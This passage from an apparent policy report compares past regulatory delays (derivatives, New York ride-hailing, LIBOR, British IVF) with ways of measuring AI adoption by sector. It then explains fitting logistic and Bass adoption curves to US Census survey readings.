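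In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose derivatives had a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed, and fourteen banks rescued it with about $3.6 billion. Congress froze the CFTC's rulemaking the following month anyway. The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 then put most privately negotiated derivatives between large parties outside the authority of the CFTC and the SEC.

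The market's growth was public knowledge. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published half-yearly figures starting with June 1998, when the face value of outstanding contracts was about $72 trillion. Ten years later it was more than $670 trillion. Face value is only the sum on which payments are calculated, so it greatly overstates the money at risk, but the contracts' market value grew about as fast, from $2.6 trillion to some $20 trillion.

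The most important gap in the statistics was credit default swaps, which insure the holder against a borrower's default. BIS did not report them separately until the end of 2004, when their face value was $6.4 trillion. Three years later it was about $58 trillion. The figures also gave only totals, so they did not show that one insurer, AIG, had sold an enormous amount of protection without setting aside enough money to pay. As with JUUL and the school survey, the indicator fitted the market of a few years earlier. A reporting rule of the kind Born asked about might have exposed AIG's position, but only if it had covered insurers' subsidiaries and someone had read the reports.

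The government's commitments to AIG reached about $182 billion. It later recovered the money with a profit, so that figure measures the size of the emergency, not the public's loss. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crash, called the 2000 Act "a key turning point" on the way to the crash. But four of the commission's ten members did not endorse its report, and some economists give derivatives a much smaller role. The harm from the delay could therefore be anything from modest to immense, depending on what caused the crisis, which is still disputed.

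The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required dealers to register, report their trades and pass standardised contracts through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect deposits from both. Reporting began at the end of 2012 and compulsory clearing in March 2013, almost fifteen years after the concept release. Writing and introducing the new rules took about two and a half of those years. For most of the remaining time, the CFTC had already raised the question and had an indicator, but was not permitted to act.

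### Ride-hailing in New York City

New York licenses the cars that ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft use, so the city could count them from the beginning. In 2015, when the Taxi and Limousine Commission counted about 63,000 for-hire vehicles of all kinds, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the companies' growth to about 1 percent a year while officials studied the effect on traffic. *NYC strikes Uber deal* (Lemire, 2015) reports that the city dropped the cap on the eve of the council's vote but kept the study. WNYC's *NYC Trying to Clamp Down on Growth of Ride-Hailing Apps, Again* (2018) attributes the reversal to fierce lobbying and an aggressive media campaign by the companies.

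The study then failed to support the cap. In *Uber's New York Win*, a commentary for the free-market Manhattan Institute, Meyer stresses the study's finding that the distance driven in central Manhattan stayed flat through 2014 and 2015 even as ride-hailing grew fast. At that stage the new trips were largely replacing yellow-taxi trips. The City of New York's *For Hire Vehicle Transportation Study* also admitted that the city's rules had generally followed the market rather than any plan for it.

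The city's trip records could not have settled the matter in 2015. App companies had to report when and where they picked up each passenger, but not where the ride ended, so the records showed how the service was spreading but very little about its effect on the roads. The city began requiring drop-off locations in 2017. Pickup records alone were enough to show the service's growth. In July 2017, Uber alone provided about 289,000 rides a day, compared with 277,000 for yellow taxis.

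On 8 August 2018 the New York City Council voted 39 to 6 to cap for-hire vehicles (De La Hoz, 2018, *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles*). The council's *Local Law No. 147* (2018) stopped new licences for twelve months and ordered another study. By then the fleet had passed 100,000 vehicles. If the 1 percent limit had covered the whole fleet from 2015 and the city had kept renewing it, there would have been about 65,000, so the three-year wait allowed roughly 35,000 more.

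This time the study found harm. A City of New York announcement put the 2019 fleet at more than 120,000, triple the number in 2010. It said that ride-hailing and other for-hire services made up 30 percent of traffic in the Manhattan core, and that their drivers were cruising without a passenger 41 percent of the time. Another City of New York report explains that the companies gained from the empty cars because having more vehicles on the road kept waiting times short, while the drivers lost income. Trip counts alone would have missed this because they leave out cars driving without passengers.

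The freeze stopped growth but left existing licences in place. To reduce traffic, the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2019) adopted rules limiting how long cars could cruise empty. A state judge struck down that limit in December 2019. By then a large fleet, 85,000 app drivers and several companies depended on the existing arrangement, and the city could stop new entrants more easily than it could change how the existing ones worked.

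The city did learn more by waiting, though. In 2015 it had a good count of the vehicles and suspected they were worsening congestion, but the evidence it had commissioned went against that suspicion. By 2018 it could show harm. Whether the wait was a mistake depends on how one weighs the harm from 35,000 extra vehicles against the benefit of the trips they provided, many of them in the outer boroughs, where taxis had always been scarce.

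### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was an average of the interest rates at which a panel of banks said they could borrow from one another. Lenders worldwide wrote it into contracts, so a mortgage might charge LIBOR plus 2 percent. Nearly everyone in its markets used it long before regulators considered replacing it, so it is a test of what a retrofit can achieve when adoption is nearly complete.

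Detection was slow. Traders had been nudging LIBOR for their own profit since at least 2005, the financial press raised doubts in 2008, and the first large fine, on Barclays, came in 2012. Britain then brought LIBOR under its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to the Financial Stability Board (2023), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, the official group that would steer the change dates from 2013.

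The decisive step came in July 2017, when Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, announced in a speech that after 2021 the authority would no longer persuade or compel banks to supply the rates. His reason was the near disappearance of the loans LIBOR was meant to measure, an indicator unrelated to how many people used LIBOR. For one currency and loan length, he said, the panel banks had made only fifteen suitable transactions in all of 2016. Markets Media, a trade publication, puts the total value of contracts tied to LIBOR and similar rates at that time at over $370 trillion.

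Most versions of the rate ended on schedule. A Financial Stability Board progress report from December 2022 lists every sterling, euro, Swiss franc and yen panel as closed at the end of 2021. Regulators gave the most widely used dollar rates eighteen more months, and the last panel closed at the end of June 2023. For contracts that people had been unable to amend, the FCA made LIBOR's administrator publish "synthetic" rates, calculated by formula from newer benchmarks without input from the banks. According to FX News Group's *FCA issues final messages before end of US dollar LIBOR panel* (2023), the last dollar versions were to stop at the end of September 2024. That date is a little over seven years after the speech.

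Several conditions made the transition work. Contracts referred to one published rate, so changing how its administrator calculated it changed them all at once, and the FCA had legal power over that administrator. Replacement rates were available. For derivatives, the industry's trade body wrote standard replacement terms that thousands of firms could adopt by signing once, without renegotiating each contract. In 2022, American lawmakers supplied a replacement rate for contracts whose terms offered no usable one. The authority that set the deadline could carry it out, because there would be no rate without the banks' submissions.

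Collaboration and careful preparation helped the move away from LIBOR, as Markets Media says, but the largest banks also wanted to be rid of the rate after paying billions in fines. A regulator with legal power over a sector's few AI vendors would be in a similar position to the FCA, but while a formula can substitute one interest rate for another, it can't replace a department of recruiters that a company has dismissed.

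### IVF in Britain

In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, an encyclopedia article on the inquiry that followed, describes British IVF at the time as largely unregulated by either the law or the medical profession.

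The British government set up the inquiry in July 1982 without waiting for adoption figures, when only a few clinics offered IVF. It acted out of unease about the first IVF birth and what might follow. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the inquiry, and her July 1984 report recommended an independent body to license clinics and embryo research.

Parliament took six more years to create one, and in the meantime the profession regulated itself. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists accepted the need for rules and set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. In February 1985, a bill that would have banned embryo research and allowed IVF only with a minister's permission won a Commons vote by 238 to 66, but ran out of parliamentary time. Doctors who wanted to continue their work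 therefore had a strong reason to show that it was supervised.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in 1990. It regulates the creation, keeping and use of embryos outside the body and the storage of eggs and sperm, and forbids certain activities without a licence, according to the explanatory notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. The new authority, the HFEA, began licensing in August 1991, nine years after the inquiry started. The EU needed less time for its AI Act, but the longer wait did little damage here because the clinics were few, easy to find and already used to inspection. The HFEA's *IVF regulation* presents the voluntary body as the authority's direct predecessor, so the law replaced a working arrangement and did not have to build one inside an established industry.

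Some of the rules written this early aged badly. The 1990 Act defined an embryo by reference to fertilisation, and in 2001 a judge held that cloned embryos, which involve no fertilisation, fell outside the definition. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within weeks, and higher courts later reversed the ruling. The Act also required clinics to consider a child's "need for a father", which worked against single women and lesbian couples. *The changing face of IVF regulation* (2014) recounts how a parliamentary committee began examining the law in 2003 and concluded that it was outmoded and urgently needed review. Parliament amended it in 2008. Despite these problems, the existing authority could keep licensing clinics while lawmakers argued about definitions.

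### Failing to detect and failing to act

| Case | When a regulator first considered the rule | When the rule took effect | Indicator | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes | 2011: 1.5% of high-school students | 2016: 16% in the latest survey | Yearly school survey, shop sales | Five years to write the rule; in 2017, a missed signal as well |
| Derivatives | 1998: $72 trillion face value | 2012–13: over $600 trillion | BIS statistics | Other agencies and Congress blocked the CFTC |
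| Ride-hailing | 2015: about 63,000 vehicles | 2018: over 100,000 | Licence counts, trip records | City withdrew the cap; harm not yet shown |
| LIBOR | 2013: almost universal | 2021–23: almost universal | Loans behind the rate | Manipulation found late; the retrofit worked |
| IVF | 1982: a few clinics | 1991: specialist clinics | None; one birth prompted action | Some definitions aged badly |

In the three cases where adoption ran ahead of the rules, the problem was mostly a failure to act. Published figures showed the growth of e-cigarettes, derivatives and ride-hailing years before the rules arrived. Even if the CFTC had detected the growth of derivatives immediately, it would have had no power to act between 2000 and 2010. Better data, specifically weekly sales by brand, could plausibly have changed one decision, the FDA's 2017 postponement.

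*Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation* (Packin and Bagby, 2020) measures regulatory delay from when an activity becomes detectable. It attributes the delay to confusion over which agency should act, resistance to creating new agencies, missing legal authority, rivalry between regulators, and legislators' reluctance. At least three of these were present in the derivatives case. FDA lacked legal authority over e-cigarettes until 2016 and had to gain it through a slow rule of its own.

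Calling all of these delays failures to act would be too harsh. An adoption indicator shows that a technology is spreading, but not whether it does harm. New York acted in 2018 on information about idle cars that it did not have in 2015. The FDA had to weigh teenagers who might start vaping against adults who might stop smoking, and scientists disagreed about the balance. In these cases, regulators detected the spread early but the harm late, so a faster count of users would not have helped them much. Drop-off records in 2015 might have helped New York more.

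The most useful indicators were unusual. LIBOR's adoption had been near its maximum for years, so it did not show when the rate had to end. Regulators could tell that LIBOR could not last from the number of real loans behind it. The equivalent for an AI system would be a measure of how it works, such as how often a human reviewer overrules it, rather than how many firms have bought it.

### Why five cases cannot give a rate

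These five cases cannot show how often regulators act too late, because they were chosen in hindsight. People write histories of technologies that caused a scandal or had an admired regulator, so the sample leaves out the many products that spread without rules and did no harm. It also leaves out harms that nobody ever traced to a technology, which are all failures to detect. The finding that regulators mostly saw the change and did not act could therefore come from the choice of cases. Even a random sample of five with three failures would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 15 and 95 percent.

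There is little systematic research on the timing of regulation. *Regulatory lags for new technology*, a set of 2013 notes on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that almost all the research its author found models delay in heavily regulated industries such as insurance and utilities, and that few studies compile data on the gap between a new technology and its first rules. The few results pointed to lags of years. Kolacz and Quintavalla compare the law's response to innovations in money, windmills and data storage over several centuries, and conclude that social change may matter more to the timing of regulation than technical change. They also selected their cases, so their work suggests an explanation but does not show how common the pattern is.

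Medicines come closest to allowing a proper count, because regulators record when each drug goes on sale and when it is withdrawn. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reviews the world literature on drugs that governments or makers withdrew after harm. The median time from the first report of an adverse reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose harms were reported soon after launch were not withdrawn any faster after the first report. Detection can also be slow. For withdrawn anti-obesity drugs, *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of ten years between launch and the first published report, although the interval has shortened over time.

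As in the five cases, earlier warning did not by itself bring earlier action. The delay may be partly justified, because a first report often describes a single patient, and a regulator who withdrew drugs on that basis would withdraw many good ones. Drug agencies also have powers, staff and reporting systems that most AI regulators lack, so three years looks optimistic for other regulators.

But the drug studies choose their cases by outcome too. They cover only withdrawn drugs. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), for example, covers medicines withdrawn after deaths. The studies leave out harmful drugs that stayed on sale and first reports of harm that proved to be false alarms. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to list new technologies before anyone knew how they turned out, then record for each when a regulator first considered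 a rule, when the rule worked, and how far adoption had gone at both dates.

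## Measuring how far AI has spread in a sector

It is hard to measure how many firms use AI because people disagree about what counts as using it and about who should answer survey questions for a firm. In early 2025, interviewers for DSIT, then the UK government's technology department, found that 21 percent of firms in finance and real estate used AI. In 2024, the country's financial regulators had put the figure for financial firms at about 75 percent. A regulator might conclude from the lower figure that there was plenty of time to act, or from the higher one that it was too late.

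### Why the figures disagree

The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a set of recommendations on the UK government's website, attributes the gap to firm size. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Its interviewers phoned 3,500 firms with at least five staff, and its analysts weighted the answers to match the mix of UK businesses, most of which are small. The regulators surveyed only financial firms, and the plan suggests that most of them were larger.

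Firm size probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In DSIT's survey, 36 percent of large firms across all sectors used AI, compared with 16 percent of firms overall. If large financial firms exceeded their sector's average by the same ratio, about 47 percent of them would use AI, still 28 points below the regulators' figure. Timing can't explain the rest, because the regulators' survey was earlier. The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question and which firms replied.

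The government repeated its survey in 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of all firms using AI had doubled from 16 to 32 percent, with finance at 39 percent and real estate at 45 percent. The results came out on 29 October 2026, but *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) dates the interviews from 7 January to 21 April. If the department keeps to this schedule, a jump in adoption in May 2026 will not show up until October 2027, 17 months later.

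Estimates of AI adoption in the US vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares two surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, while a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put the figure at 78 percent. The Census figure counts each firm equally, whereas the Atlanta figure weights firms by number of employees and so estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The weighting makes a large difference because firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

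Allen thinks the mix of firms in each survey accounts for a considerable share of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises the rate from 18 to 32 percent, so weighting accounts for 14 of the gap's 60 points. Much of the rest may come from who answers and how they interpret the question. Allen notes that the Census Bureau originally worded its question cautiously, to capture significant use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firm uses AI.

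The Atlanta survey is the American part of *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The full study found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years. So 69 percent of firms in a sector could use AI while depending on it very little.

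British sources also differ in whom they survey. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, surveys firms and working people separately. Etheridge and Morais, in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, analysed answers that the British Chambers of Commerce collected from nearly 700 small and medium firms.

| Who answered | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,503 firms, by phone | January–April 2026 | 32% | Ingham |
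| Firms with 10 or more staff | June 2026 | 35% | ONS |
| Nearly 700 small and medium firms | Early 2026 | Over 50% | Etheridge and Morais |
| Working people, about use for work or education | May–June 2026 | 55% | ONS |
| Senior executives of UK firms | November 2025–January 2026 | 71% | Yotzov and colleagues |

Weighting firms by number of employees can't explain why more working people than firms report using AI. Even among firms with 250 or more staff, only 49 percent told the ONS that they used it, compared with 55 percent of working people. Some of those people probably use AI at firms that report none, though the 55 percent also includes the self-employed and people who use it for education. DSIT's interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, and the department accepts that this misses tools that staff use without telling anyone. The firm and its regulator would not know,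 for example, about an employee who pastes CVs into a chatbot.

The right measure of adoption depends on what a regulator wants to estimate. A regulator estimating how many firms would have to fill in a form needs the share of firms using AI. To estimate how many people a system affects, it needs the share of decisions, which none of these surveys measured.

### The Census Bureau's two-week survey

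The fastest official series is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses into six panels of 200,000 and surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each firm is asked once every 12 weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms replied to each survey. The results for the two weeks that ended on 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October, a detection delay of 18 days.

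The series has run since September 2023, and the Bureau has changed the question twice. It first asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that the share rose from 3.7 percent at the start to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as payroll and marketing. The first reading under the new wording was 17.3 percent, and most of the increase came from the change in the question.

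No single constant can correct the old figures for the break, because the new wording raised rates by different proportions in different sectors. By Allen's figures, the rate in professional services rose by roughly half when the wording changed, from about 23 to 33 percent, while the rate in manufacturing more than doubled, from about 5 to 12 percent. A regulator who scaled up the old manufacturing series by the national ratio would have estimated 8 or 9 percent rather than 12.

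The first wording also seems to have produced a false signal. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, describes a chart that the investment firm Apollo published in September 2025 under a title about AI adoption trending down at large companies. The rate for firms with 250 or more staff had slipped from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Two months later the question changed, so the old series can't show whether the dip lasted. Under the new wording, the rate for these firms rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to about 41 percent in October, so adoption had almost certainly not peaked before the summer dip.

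The second change followed an executive order. Since 19 October 2026, the questionnaire has asked whether a firm used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence or AI. Respondents could plausibly have taken the new name to mean something far more advanced than a chatbot and answered no. The two-week readings are in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a healthcare consultancy's copy of the Census data. They match the 17 to 20 percent range for December 2025 to May 2026 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

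The national rate was 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2 and 25.0 percent in the next two. Successive readings come from different panels, so comparing each panel with its own answers from 12 weeks earlier is fairer.

| Two weeks ending | Name in the question | Rate | Same panel, 12 weeks earlier | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 September 2026 | AI | 23.8% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
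| 20 September 2026 | AI | 23.8% | 21.7% | 2.1 |
| 4 October 2026 | AI | 24.6% | 21.5% | 3.1 |
| 18 October 2026 | SI | 24.2% | 21.8% | 2.4 |
| 1 November 2026 | SI | 25.0% | 22.4% | 2.6 |

The gains after the change are within the range of those before it. If the new name put firms off, it probably lowered the national rate by less than a point.

The figures for a single sector are noisier. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent when the survey was reworded. It also fell by three points between two surveys in January and February 2026, when the wording stayed the same, and recovered two weeks later. Kent Applied averages the sector's readings over 12 weeks, one full cycle of panels. A sector regulator would have to do the same, so the delay before it learned of a real change would be weeks longer than the 18-day figure.

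### A ladder of measures

All these surveys mainly measure whether a firm uses AI at all, but the lock-in point for an oversight requirement depends more on how the firm uses it. The table lists six measures, in rough order of dependence on AI, to show how much any-use figures leave out. The readings are the closest available for the UK, and the last column is a judgement based on the causes of lock-in.

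| Measure | Nearest UK reading | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 32% of firms (2026) | How many firms would have to register |
| Regular use | 80% of users at least weekly, or about 13% of all firms (2025) | How fast unlogged outputs pile up |
| Use in decisions about people | None; 26% of firms using or planning to use AI apply it in HR or plan to (2025) | When missing records start to weaken an audit |
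| Use the organisation calls critical | 14% rate it of high or critical importance (2026) | The cost of refusing or withdrawing a system |
| Action without prior human approval | 2% of users do no checking, or about 0.3% of all firms (2025) | The cost of adding human review |
| Inability to work without it | None | The cost of human review and of withdrawal |

The first two rows are weak indicators of lock-in. A firm whose staff use a chatbot every day to draft emails could stop tomorrow with only some complaints. The other four rows are directly relevant to lock-in, but official statistics cover them worst.

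The HR figure counts firms that use AI to write job adverts, which needs no audit, together with firms that use it to reject applicants and firms that only plan to use AI. The share is 53 percent for large firms, but it doesn't show how many applicants AI systems have rejected.

The 14 percent figure is the closest thing to a measure of dependence. Ingham gives it as a share of "businesses", which could mean all businesses or only those using AI. If it means all businesses, nearly half of those using AI consider it very important. If it means only those using AI, between 4 and 5 percent of all businesses consider it very important. A reader needs the survey's data tables to know which is correct.

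Firms' reports of human checking may be unreliable. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 67 percent of users reported significant human input or checking of AI outputs, but the respondents were responsible for technology and may never have seen the checking done. A recruiter who approves every AI ranking in two seconds could also count as checking. The share of outputs that reviewers change would be better evidence, and firms that keep logs could easily calculate it.

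Inability to work without AI is the hardest to measure, because a firm may not know until the system fails. A regulator could ask when the firm last did the task without the tool, how many current staff have ever done so, and how long a day's work would take them without it. Staff cuts are a partial clue. Etheridge and Morais found that about one in ten firms in their sample had a bespoke AI system, and roughly one in five of those reported staff cuts directly attributable to AI, compared with 3 percent of firms with only generic tools. A survey that counted bespoke systems separately would be a better guide to the loss of skilled reviewers than one that reported only that over half of firms use AI.

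Firms do not necessarily go through these uses in order. An employer can let a tool reject applicants in the tool's first week, before anyone there regularly uses AI for anything else. AI can also spread to many more firms while the typical firm's use of it grows only slightly. In the ONS survey, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled between late 2023 and June 2026, but the average number of AI technologies used by AI-using firms rose only from about 1.4 to 1.6. In June 2026, only 10 percent of AI-using firms said they used it extensively.

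Economists also lack comparable data across countries on high-intensity use of AI in core business functions. The SUERF brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* describes research that had to rely on estimates instead.

### Other ways to count

Surveys are one of seven kinds of source a regulator could use. The survey delays below come from the cases above, and the other entries are judgements.

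| Source | Speed | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | 18 days to 10 months after the use they describe | High for the government, small for each firm | Small firms dominate the count; respondents may not know |
| Regulators' surveys | Often years apart | Moderate | Covers supervised firms, often the larger ones |
| Payment and usage data | Days or weeks | Low, if the companies that hold the data share it | Misses free tools and AI built into other software |
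| Licences and billing codes | Weeks or months | Low where the scheme already exists | Covers only uses that need a licence or earn a separate fee |
| Procurement records | Before use begins | Moderate, since someone has to read the contracts | Mostly public bodies; contracts may not mention AI |
| Incident reports | After something goes wrong | Low | Depends on willingness to report; no total to divide by |
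| Mandatory registers | As fast as the filing deadline | High to set up, and firms bear much of it | Misses firms that do not file or say the rule does not apply |

Regulators can ask more specific questions in their own surveys than a general survey would include, but they may run them too rarely. In July 2026 the financial adoption plan still relied on the 75 percent figure from 2024, while the regulators worked on an update. The government's survey showed adoption in the sector roughly doubling in a year, so a figure that old is nearly useless as a warning.

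Payment data show adoption much sooner than surveys do. *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic* (Cawley, 2026) reported in October 2026 that small firms' spending on AI tools had reached a new high. Shop scanner data similarly showed JUUL's growth before the school survey did. But a payment to an AI company does not show whether the buyer uses AI to draft newsletters or to score tenants. Payment data also miss a good deal of use, because free software is the most common route to AI in manufacturing, retail and hospitality, according to the ONS. A firm that uses a free tool has probably never negotiated a contract in which it could have asked for logs.

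Registers and licences give the most reliable counts, as New York's vehicle licences did for ride-hailing. A register of AI systems could also record the vendor, the purpose and whether a person approves each output, which would supply much of the information missing from the ladder. But a government has to pass a rule to create one. Since registration is one of the easiest requirements to add later, a regulator can reasonably set up a register first and use the data to decide on other requirements.

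Incident reports are the only source in the table that measures harm. The financial adoption plan recommends a voluntary database of AI incidents and near misses that would not name the firms involved. Anonymity should encourage reporting, but it would also stop a regulator from matching incidents to a firm's size or vendor, or from telling whether a rise in reports reflected more harm or more willingness to report. Nor could the regulator calculate an incident rate, because it would not know how many users the reports came from.

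Buying patterns are worth tracking separately because they show who could carry out a rule. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 71 percent of firms using AI for text had bought a ready-made product and 14 percent had built or adapted their own. The financial plan says UK banks have no viable alternative to a few global AI and cloud providers, most of them outside direct regulatory oversight. A regulator would want to know what share of a sector depends on each provider, which a count of users does not measure.

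### A checklist for a usable series

A sector regulator starting or choosing a series should look for four things:

- Fixed wording. The question should name the activity, such as "ranking or rejecting job applicants", and should not rely on the term "AI", whose meaning shifts from year to year. A question about ranking applicants would have survived both of the Census changes.

- A known denominator. Each figure should state whether it is a share of firms, workers, users or decisions, and which sizes of firm it leaves out. Publishing the rate both by firm and by employment costs almost nothing once the answers are in.

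- An overlap whenever the wording changes. The Census Bureau could have sent the old question to half of one panel and the new one to the other half. With about 10,000 replies to each version, the comparison would have detected a difference of a little over one percentage point. Repeating it for all six panels would have detected about half a point. A sector series with a few hundred replies would need a much longer overlap.

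- A question on planned use, with a date in it. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these answers with what happened. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14 percent. By late 2025 they were close: just over 20 percent expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did. The British question, which set no date, gave much poorer warning. In DSIT's 2025 survey 16 percent of firms used AI and another 5 percent planned to, yet a year later 32 percent used it. Even if every firm with a plan had carried it out, about a third of the 2026 users would have come from firms that had told interviewers they had no plans. Signing up for a chatbot takes minutes, so many firms may never have a plan to report.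 Planned use is likely to give better warning for systems that a firm must budget for and install, which are also the ones that are hardest to remove.

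## Fitting an adoption curve and knowing what it cannot tell you

Analysts usually forecast adoption by fitting an S-shaped curve to past survey readings and extending it. This method predicts the adoption rate a few months or a year ahead tolerably well, but it is bad at predicting when growth will peak or at what level adoption will stop rising.

### The logistic and Bass equations

The logistic curve follows from one equation:

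y′ = k y (1 − y/L)

Here y is the adoption rate, y′ is how fast it is rising, k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and adoption grows by about the same proportion each year. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. With k at 0.5 per year and a ceiling of 80 percent, adoption rises by 3.6 percentage points a year when it is at 8 percent, 10 points at 40 percent, and 3.6 points at 72 percent.

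Solving the equation gives the adoption rate at any time t:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The new symbol, t₀, is the date of the inflection point. Fitting a logistic curve means estimating k, L and t₀.

Frank Bass published a variant in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer durables:

y′ = (p + q y/L)(L − y)

L − y is the share of the group that will adopt but has not done so yet. Each year a fraction p of this remaining share adopts regardless of what others do, perhaps because of advertising. A further fraction, q y/L, adopts because others already have, and this fraction grows as adoption spreads. Marketing researchers call p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic equation with k equal to q. If p is 0.03 and q is 0.4, growth peaks six years after launch, at 46 percent of the ceiling.

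To fit either model, a computer program starts with guesses for the unknown numbers, calculates the adoption rate they imply on each survey date, and adds up the squared differences from the actual readings. It then adjusts the guesses until the total is as small as possible. If the ceiling L is known, an analyst can fit the logistic model by hand, because ln(y/(L − y)) rises in a straight line with slope k and reaches zero on the inflection date.

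### Why early readings do not show the ceiling

Suppose adoption is 4 percent and k is 0.5. Adoption then rises by 1.8 percentage points a year if the ceiling is 40 percent and by 1.9 if it is 80 percent. No survey of firms could reliably detect that difference, and a slightly higher k with the lower ceiling would produce the same growth anyway.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even perfect early data can fail to reveal the ceiling. It replaces the bracket in the logistic equation with one that stays at exactly 1 until adoption reaches half the ceiling, then starts to fall. Curves of this kind with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the lowest one reaches half its ceiling, so an infinite number of error-free readings from before that point would not show which curve they came from. Three error-free readings are enough to find all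 three numbers if the process is truly logistic, but nobody knows in advance that it is, and real readings have errors.

Sandberg and colleagues simulated two epidemics in a population made up of two groups, one with 10 percent of the people and the other with 90 percent. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations, but the case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so forecasts made from the counts on day 17 would have been the same for both. There is reason to expect something similar with new technology, because early adoption data come from the keenest users, who may behave quite differently from the rest.

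With noisy data, a fit tends to put the inflection point near the present. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to another simulated epidemic as cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one stayed close to the date of each forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tended towards twice the current level, which is the same error, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point.

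Forecasters have wrongly predicted peaks on important questions. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak while production kept rising. In July 2020 Peipei Wang and colleagues predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak in late October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that total.

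The Bass model has the same weakness. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, note that estimated ceilings often lie close to the number of adopters in the last period observed. When they refitted the model to twelve innovations as later data came in, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5 percent on average and lowered the imitation coefficient by about 10 percent. Simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right gave similar results, so a wrong model can't be the whole explanation. Under conditions typical of marketing data, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low. Making the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

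Fits improve once the data cover more of the curve. In *Determination of the uncertainties in S-curve logistic fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data. Modis's rule of thumb from that work is that the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one nine times out of ten if the readings cover at least half the curve and each has an error of no more than 10 percent. So a forecaster who estimated a ceiling of 60 percent could expect the true ceiling to be roughly between 50 and 75 percent. But the rule assumes that growth is logistic, and a forecaster can't tell whether the readings cover half the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

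A fitted curve tends to show adoption about to slow down when most of its growth may still be ahead, which is the more dangerous error for a regulator.

### Three curves through the Census figures

The Census Bureau's two-week survey provides real data for fitting a curve. Kent Applied tabulates the readings for all US businesses with employees, which rise from 17.3 percent for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 to 24.6 percent for those ending 4 October 2026. The Bureau kept the same wording throughout that period.

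Two readings cannot determine three numbers, so the forecaster has to assume a ceiling. With a ceiling of 60 percent, the steps are:

1. In November 2025, ln(17.3/42.7) = −0.903.
2. In October 2026, ln(24.6/35.4) = −0.364.
3. The value rose by 0.540 in 322 days, or 0.882 years, so k = 0.612 per year.
4. It has another 0.364 to rise before reaching zero, which takes 0.364/0.612 = 0.595 years. The inflection falls in early May 2027.
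5. A year after the last reading, the value is −0.364 + 0.612 = 0.248, and adoption is 60/(1 + e^(−0.248)) = 33.7 percent.

The table gives the results for three ceilings. All three curves pass exactly through both readings.
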